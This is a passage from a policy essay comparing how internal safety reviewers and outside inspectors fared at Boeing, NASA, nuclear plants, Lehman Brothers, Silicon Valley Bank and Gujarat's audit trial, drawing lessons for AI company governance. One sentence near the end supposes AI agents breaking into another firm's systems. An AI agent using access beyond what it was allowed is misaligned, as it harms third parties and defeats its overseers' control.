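Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

The committee found that Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid that training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time. Boeing's lawyers replied that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the decision record limits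 that name to internal use.

In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that no requirement had been violated and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never learned of the question. Several representatives also knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to.

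Boeing overrode the representatives mainly by bypassing the review. It presented a new system as an extension of an old one, much as a manager might class a new AI model as an update. Colleagues explained away the representatives' doubts before the FAA could hear them, so nobody had to overrule the representatives formally.

Boeing had evidence of the problem at the time. In November 2016 it surveyed its 1,500 representatives, and more than 520 responded. Of those, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who had perceived pressure had done so more than once. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the committee sometimes writes of pressure that people "experienced" and sometimes, more cautiously, of "potential" pressure. Even so, about 200 of the people who signed for the regulator reported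 perceiving undue pressure. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure, but that is little evidence that they felt safe doing so.

Boeing's factory staff had no more success. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, asked the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. By Pierson's account, he pointed out that the military would stop in such conditions and was told that "the military is not a profit-making organization". The Seattle Times reported that managers ruled out a pause partly because of its likely effect on the share price. This was a clear case of managers overruling a safety concern under investor pressure, though the committee found no evidence that production faults contributed to the crashes.

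### When the regulator sides with the company

The FAA's managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed a steel container around the lithium batteries of the 787 Dreamliner in case they caught fire. Managers did not support him and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without the container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet for three and a half months and then required a steel container.

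The FAA's fines were small. In 2015 it settled a series of cases against Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. The total of $36 million was less than Boeing's average daily gross profit in 2018. A quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered a 2020 survey. Of the respondents in the certification service, 56% thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions.

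### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still chooses its representatives, but the FAA must now approve each new one and assign them safety advisers from its own staff. The company may not restrict the representatives' contact with the agency, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, so it should matter less if a representative stays silent.

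The law also ordered an outside review. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference with its representatives by moving their management away from the design engineers and business units. Boeing had also appointed an ombudsperson for them.

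But retaliation was still possible, especially through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Some representatives said their managers had treated them differently after they raised concerns, or had changed their assignments when they hadn't asked for a change. Others had a new supervisor on paper but rarely dealt with that person and still reported to the old one. The company supervisor, who influenced a representative's pay and career, could also take part in the annual audit of the representative's work for the FAA. Some interviewees also said Boeing had made agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the representatives and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either.

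The panel relied mostly on qualitative evidence and could not say how common retaliation was. Some interviewees mentioned a briefing from Boeing's lawyers beforehand, which may have made them guarded. The panel did find that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for Boeing's executives in 2022.

Senator Maria Cantwell told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that interference was still occurring and that the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, not the six months the panel had suggested. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) in September 2024.

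A year later the FAA proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on schedule, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. This happened after the reorganisation, when the new law was in force. The FAA had already investigated Boeing in 2019 and 2020 over its handling of delegated work, reportedly because of undue pressure, according to a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

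The FAA renewed the delegation in 2025 for three years. Since September 2025 it has also let Boeing again issue some of the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over that task in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

### Challenger: a customer's pressure on a contractor

NASA has no outside regulator for its own crewed flights. It inspects the spacecraft, decides whether to fly and runs the launch itself, and its contractors' engineers often know the hardware best.

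On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

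Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers who had objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager signed it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

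The presidential commission that investigated concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. The inspectors' own employer had overruled them at that customer's urging. The NASA officials with the final say on the launch never learned of the objection.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less sinister account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, which required numerical evidence, and that the engineers' numbers were weak. The engineers' charts showed launches with damaged seals, including one in warm weather, but left out the launches without damage. Including those makes the pattern much clearer, because every launch in the coolest weather had damage and few of the warmer ones did. On Vaughan's account, the engineers lost partly because the company and its customer did not accept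 their kind of evidence. The same thing happened to OpenAI's testers in April 2025.

Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were safe to fly, but that night its engineers felt they had to prove the launch would fail.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. Seventeen years later, it lost another crew in a similar way.

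In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers made three requests for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit, and managers let none of them go through. The managers saw no need for images without proof that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers could not provide without images. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

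This override worked by depriving the reviewers of what they needed, whereas an earlier one had been closer to bypassing the review. Foam had struck another shuttle in October 2002, and managers declined to class the strike as an anomaly, a label that would have obliged them to deal with it before the next flight.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the meetings but said little. The safety offices at NASA's centres got much of their money from the shuttle programme, so inspectors who annoyed its managers risked their own funding. The board proposed an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have sole power over waivers. Programme managers could not then have relabelled the foam strike, and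 they could not quietly relax a standard before a launch.

NASA created its technical authority in 2004 and 2005 under its chief engineer, who issued warrants to named experts in each technical field. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it soon replaced the warrants with a looser arrangement. Senior engineering, safety and health staff at NASA's centres now hold technical authority, and their pay does not come from the programmes they check. They can take a disagreement up a separate chain as far as the administrator. Under NASA's rules, a dispute should preferably be settled before anyone acts, but a programme manager may proceed at risk in the meantime if the next level up is told.

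So NASA kept the separate funding and gave up some of the hold power. The effect showed in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its tank. Griffin overruled them and gave his reasons in public. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, which does not prove Griffin right, because even risky launches usually succeed. But everyone at the agency knew who had objected and who had taken responsibility.

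### Starliner: the objection that held

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on a test flight meant to last about eight days. On the way, the capsule leaked helium and five of its small thrusters shut down, although four later recovered. Boeing ran tests on the ground and argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely. Some of NASA's engineers doubted this, because nobody could predict how the thrusters would behave on the return.

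NASA's managers discussed the disagreement openly that August. On 24 August, after the agency's representatives at a review voted unanimously, NASA announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed safely two weeks later. Wilmore and Williams came back in March 2025 in a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

The caution should be judged by what NASA knew in August, not by the safe landing. But NASA's safety system did not work well throughout the mission. Thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and NASA put a crew on board without fully understanding why. In February 2026 it classed the crewed flight as a mishap of its most serious type, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised leadership and decision-making more than the hardware.

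### Why the objection held in 2024

| Case | Form of override | Who decided | Who would have paid most for a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2013–2017 | Bypassing the review | Boeing, on most tasks | Boeing |
| 787 batteries, before 2011 | Overruling | Boeing, after FAA managers stepped back | Boeing |
| Challenger, 1986 | Overruling | NASA, on the advice of Thiokol's managers | NASA, and Thiokol if its customer took offence |
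| Columbia, 2003 | Starving the reviewers; earlier, bypassing | Shuttle managers | The shuttle programme |
| Discovery, 2006 | Overruling, in public | NASA's administrator | NASA |
| Starliner, 2024 | None | NASA | Boeing |

Boeing had the most to lose if the capsule returned empty. It had a fixed-price contract and had already booked losses of about $1.6 billion on the capsule, and the decision showed publicly that its customer did not trust the product. But NASA made the decision, and refusing did it comparatively little harm because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home. OpenAI had a similar cushion when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the six-week case, the company would have no such cushion if its customers left for the rival.

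NASA's rules also require people whose lives are at risk, or their representative, to consent to that risk, and the astronaut office took part in the Starliner decision. No one has an equivalent role for a hospital that an AI model might help to attack.

NASA's leaders said that Challenger and Columbia had weighed on them. Remembering those accidents probably helped, but remembering Challenger had not prevented the loss of Columbia in 2003. In 2024, unlike in 2003, the doubts reached the top of the agency, through people whose pay did not depend on the programme. Because NASA had all of these conditions at once, this single case can't show which was decisive.

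The MAX also complicates the argument that investors will back safety to protect their own money, because that motive is of little use when they don't know about a danger. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a redesign before certification would have. Shareholders would have wanted MCAS fixed if they had known about the problem, but the committee found that even the project's chief engineer approved the system without fully understanding it.

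### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft have agreed safety standards. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have methods for estimating whether a design meets that standard. An inspector who says that a design falls short can therefore cite a rule that the company did not write, whereas a reviewer at an AI company usually has to rely on a threshold that the company chose and can change. However, aviation's standards did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations, which did not address much of what mattered.

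An airliner also needs a licence before it can be sold, so a representative who withholds a signature can block a sale until Boeing resolves the issue, whereas an AI company can release a model without a reviewer's approval. Managers pressured the representatives because they needed those signatures. If AI companies needed signatures from their own staff, those staff could expect the same pressure.

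After a failure, the FAA can ground every aircraft of a type. It did so in January 2024, within a day of a panel blowing out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and then capped Boeing's production of the MAX. The threat of a grounding makes internal warnings valuable to the company, because ignoring one can stop sales for months. No American regulator has comparable standing power over AI models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. But once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy, and no order would recover them all.

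## Nuclear power and banking: internal checks with a government inspector on site

The FAA had about 45 people to oversee Boeing while the company certified most of the 737 MAX itself. American regulators stay much closer to nuclear plants and large banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Federal Reserve assigns a standing team of examiners to each large bank it supervises. Both industries also have internal inspectors, and some of their worst failures happened with both kinds of inspector in place.

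### Who inspects a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant has inspectors from its owner, its industry and the government. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require the owner to have quality assurance staff with enough authority and independence from cost and schedule pressures to raise problems. Senior engineers also review safety questions in committees.

The nuclear industry's own inspectors come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams watch operators at work, grade the plant on a scale where 5 is the worst, and give the chief executive the results in private. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, though in the 1980s the industry's insurer required its reports as a condition of coverage.

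In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and credited INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the risk that plant owners shared, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies face some of the same risk. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania lost no customers by telling one in Ohio about a faulty valve, whereas an AI company that shared its test failures would be informing its competitors.

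The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. They work on site full time, can walk into the control room unannounced, and move on after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. They report to an agency that can order a reactor to shut down.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned it jointly with other utilities. The plant had all of these inspectors. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company's board a history of the inspectors' findings. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the history to the NRC.

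In December 1984 INPO found that performance at the plant was declining, and told the company's two top executives. Plant managers believed that if they enforced high standards, their superiors might overrule them. INPO returned in December 1985, sooner than usual, found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant its lowest grade. The executives were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again, and in April 1986 he met both men privately after an incident with the control rods.

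The NRC's warnings that year were no more effective. In June it criticised management for failing to correct the causes of the plant's problems, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. The company responded with improvement plans and a reorganisation. INPO raised the plant's grade by one step.

People working inside the plant supplied the information that led to its shutdown. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to join the operating shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. When the engineers told management what they saw and nothing changed, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

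Staff interviewed by the company made worse allegations. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights. Operators had reportedly thrown out a company quality inspector, to laughter, when he came to monitor a shift change. His right to inspect did little good without managers who would discipline the people ejecting him. The resident inspectors evidently missed the sleeping too, and the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that many of the problems occurred at night.

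Even the shutdown did not persuade the company's leaders at first. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had traced the problems to the plant and cleared headquarters. The next day the consultant's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had told the company so weeks earlier. INPO then gave the plant its lowest grade again. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

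In his letter to the board, Pate blamed headquarters and called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the nation. He asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned within days.

He had a point about the substance, because INPO had been complaining about weak supervision and accountability since 1984. But by 1988 the reactors were idle, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency had closed the plant because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, and only a tiny part of that was its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the agency's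 history.

Pate also warned against adding too many inspectors. The recovery plan included quality staff on every shift to watch the operators, a larger quality department, a stronger review board, outside experts, and more groups to check that these checks worked. He thought some of this was necessary, but he expected that all of it together would make line managers feel that senior management did not trust them, and would make it harder to hold them responsible. An AI company with a safety committee, an advisory group, auditors and several outside evaluators could have the same problem if the head of a research project came to regard safety as those groups' job.

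### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the regulator itself gave way. After other plants found cracks in the metal nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC wanted the reactors most at risk to be inspected by the end of 2001. The inspection required a shutdown, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

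NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. The agency shelved it and let the reactor run until 16 February, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. In early March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the lid. The hole was about four by five inches across and six inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and only the thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's pressurised water. Nothing burst, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

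The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that its staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks in large part because they worried about the owner's finances, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. He also found that the agency had in effect come to demand proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although under its own standard a lack of reasonable assurance of safety was enough. If the staff had put the chance of dangerous damage at one in three, for example, they would have been far from both reasonable assurance of safety and proof of a problem, and nobody could get proof while the reactor was running.

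The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report. NRC (2003) called it "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and said that the order had turned out to be unnecessary, but that NRC staff had been prudent to prepare it. The dispute is partly about motive, which is hard to prove. But if the inspector general was right, the NRC gave weight to the company's costs despite holding no shares in it, so owning no shares is not enough to make an outside enforcer firm.

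The NRC also lacked good information. Evidence of the corrosion went back to at least 1998, and in 2000 the plant's resident inspector saw a photograph (reproduced by GAO) of rust and boric acid on the lid, but the reactor ran for almost two more years. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when they argued for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The company had already lost more than that in production because the plant stayed shut until 2004. The NRC separately fined it more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

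These penalties far exceeded anything the owner could have saved by running for another six weeks. They did not deter the owner, presumably because nobody who made the decision expected to find a hole in the lid. As at Boeing, the threat of a large loss had little effect on people who did not know how bad the problem was.

### The chief risk officer and Lehman Brothers

In a large bank, the nearest equivalent to a safety officer is the chief risk officer, who leads the second of the three lines of defence. This executive adds up the bank's exposures across all its businesses and challenges the traders and lenders who create them. The bank sets limits on how much it could lose, and the risk officer's job is to raise the alarm when a business goes over one.

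Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, had a chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that senior managers had disregarded the firm's risk managers, policies and limits. They raised its overall risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. They also left many of its property and private equity investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis. In 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic out of the post and gave it to its former finance chief.

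Lehman's managers overruled the risk staff on particular deals, rewrote the risk limit when the firm exceeded it, and replaced the person responsible for the limit. Valukas thought that most of these decisions were business judgments for which a court would probably not hold the executives liable. He also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, knew the firm was exceeding its limits and accepted this.

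Risk officers without authority seem to have been common. In a comment on a later bank failure, published by the risk managers' association GARP (2023), a veteran of several large banks recalled that regulators had let some of them grow quickly because they had invested heavily in risk management. He later learned that their risk staff had almost no authority. Two of those banks went out of business in 2008.

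### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had no acting chief risk officer for most of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and her successor started in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose fast in 2022.

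The bank had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, when Izurieta stopped working as risk officer, it responded to a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. It also removed hedges against rising rates. From July it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals, and it adopted less cautious test assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review adds that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. One director told examiners that controls always lag growth.

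On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning.

The bank's examiners had identified many of these problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Six, from November 2021, concerned its ability to meet withdrawals. Three, from May 2022, concerned its board, risk management and internal audit. A finding requires a bank to fix a problem but lets it keep doing business in the meantime. Examiners discussed lowering the bank's governance rating in late 2021, but because an earlier team had rated it satisfactory only months before, they waited until August 2022. They then planned a memorandum of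 understanding, an agreement that commits a bank to specific fixes, but it was still a draft when the bank collapsed more than seven months later.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. Supervisors also spent fewer hours on the bank for several years while it was growing. Staff never received an order to be lenient, and the review found no written policy that required it.

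The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but it also blamed its own supervisors for failing "to take forceful enough action". Michael Barr, who led the review, had some reason to emphasise the lighter approach, because a predecessor in his post had directed it. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had enough power and needed to use it on the risks that can make a bank fail. The open findings give this view some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned information technology and data and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In three successive annual examinations, examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk, but they raised them only as advice until November 2022.

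Both explanations are probably right. Examiners who expect their superiors to demand a lot of evidence may prefer findings they can easily document, such as a missing access control, to a forecast that depositors will panic. An AI regulator could make the same choice, citing a company for late paperwork while its staff argue about whether a model is dangerous.

### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

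Individual failures cannot show whether internal risk staff usually help, since nobody investigates a bank that avoided a disaster. Ellul and Yerramilli examined the question across the industry in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013. Of the 100 largest American bank holding companies at the end of 2007, they studied the 72 listed on the stock market, which held 78% of the banking system's assets.

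For each bank and year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from public filings. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance and whether it met more often than the average committee.

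The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample.

| What Ellul and Yerramilli compared | Difference for a bank one standard deviation higher on the index |
|---|---|
| Tail risk in 2007–2008, by strength of risk control in 2005–2006 | About 11% lower |
| Tail risk in 1995–2010, by strength in the previous year | 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method |
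| Return on assets in 1995–2010, by strength in the previous year | About 16% higher |

On a typical bad day, a bank with stronger controls lost 4.1% to 4.4%, compared with 4.7% for the average bank, a real but modest effect. Banks with stronger controls before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli first found that these banks had bought fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result disappeared once they adjusted more fully for bank size.

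In calm years, the index was unrelated to share returns. If investors didn't value strong risk controls until the crisis, a risk officer could expect little support from them in 2005, when it would have been most useful. Schuett may be right that safety protects investors' money, but investors may still have little reason to back an inspector in an ordinary year.

Cautious banks may choose both low risk and powerful risk officers, in which case the officers deserve little credit for the low risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this in several ways. The link between strong risk controls and low risk held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in attitude between banks. It also held when they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They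 concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, but believed that both explanations mattered and were hard to separate. They also found that the banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk controls than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster, which points towards culture.

The index also records rank, pay and meetings, which are weak evidence of whether anyone listened. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so the title no longer distinguished the safe banks from the others. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, comparing each bank with itself over time, neither was reliably linked to tail risk. A company that copied only one part of the arrangement might not get the same benefit.

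All 72 banks also had government supervisors, so the study measures what a strong internal function adds when a regulator is already watching. It cannot show that the same function would work at an AI company without a regulator.

### Delay and the burden of proof

Outside inspectors in both industries often found the problem long before anyone forced the company to act. INPO first warned about Peach Bottom 27 months before the shutdown. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed 16 months after the findings on withdrawals, and regulators never issued the enforcement agreement. An AI company releasing a major model every 110 days could have released seven in the first period and four in the second.

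Officials spent some of that time gathering evidence and some giving companies a chance to improve. But in each case the reactor or the bank kept running while they decided, so the people who wanted to continue only had to wait. The NRC had to issue an order to stop Davis-Besse, and bank examiners had to get several offices to agree before they could put a bank under formal restraint.

A new model can be treated differently because it is not yet in use. If an inspector must sign off on its launch, each week of indecision delays the company's launch instead of prolonging a risk to the public. A training run or a group of agents already working inside the company is more like the reactor at Davis-Besse, because it is already running. Under OpenAI's rule of pausing such work by default after a serious alarm, the people who want to continue have to justify doing so. The NRC could have done much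 the same in 2001 by making the 31 December shutdown automatic for any plant that had not inspected its nozzles.

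## What changes when inspectors answer to someone outside: experiments and field studies

Peach Bottom and Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of inspectors, but we can't know from either case what those inspectors would have done if someone else had paid them. An experiment can test this. The most relevant one took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's environmental regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors for about half of a group of factories.

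### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996 a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to send the regulator an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported the results. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence to audit.

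In practice the safeguards did little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audits were unreliable. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors cannot have taken all their measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports.

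### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
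- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys under both systems.

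| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors reported 73% of smoke particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

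Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and it shrinks by almost half if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

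Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Auditors reported much higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors can profit from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee, and without repeat checks they can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

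### What India did next

Gujarat kept much of the design. Since 2015 a computer system has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Plants pay for their own audits again, but the price is fixed and they don't choose the auditor. J-PAL gives no figures on whether reports have stayed honest in the state-wide version.

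India's national audit rules of 2025 instead bar auditors from projects with which they have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that conflict-of-interest rules aren't enough when an auditor's income depends on satisfied clients. It calls for pooled fees, random assignment and repeat audits, which were the main parts of the Gujarat trial.

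A later trial in the city of Surat tested the effect of consequences separately from the effect of measurement. All 344 factories in the trial were already installing devices that send live readings of smoke particles to the regulator. The researchers put a random half into a market where plants trade a limited number of pollution permits. Those factories emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, and Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work* reports 99% compliance in the market. Both groups had the same type of monitor, so the difference came from giving each unit of pollution a price.

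### Why more inspections did little

During the audit trial, the same economists tested government inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Although these inspectors already worked for the state, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly.

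The regulator had already been sending its inspectors where it expected trouble. Plants it thought were dirtiest could get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants that faced heavy penalties. In the economists' simulations, visits chosen by the regulator led to three times as much clean-up as the same number of random visits. The economists also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so it could have chosen even better.

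Random assignment helped in the audit trial because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor, but in the inspection trial it stopped inspectors from using what they knew. An AI regulator could pick evaluators at random and still choose which companies they evaluate, for instance one whose agents had just broken into another firm's systems.

Workplace inspections in the United States worked even without targeting, unlike the extra visits in Gujarat. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* examines inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, some of which the agency had assigned at random. Serious injuries and illnesses fell by 9% over the following five years. As in Gujarat, targeting would have improved the inspections. Choosing workplaces by their predicted benefit could have prevented 66% more injuries at the inspected sites for the same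 cost.

### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The American chemical industry had a poor public reputation after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. To police itself, its trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. In the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish members who fell short.

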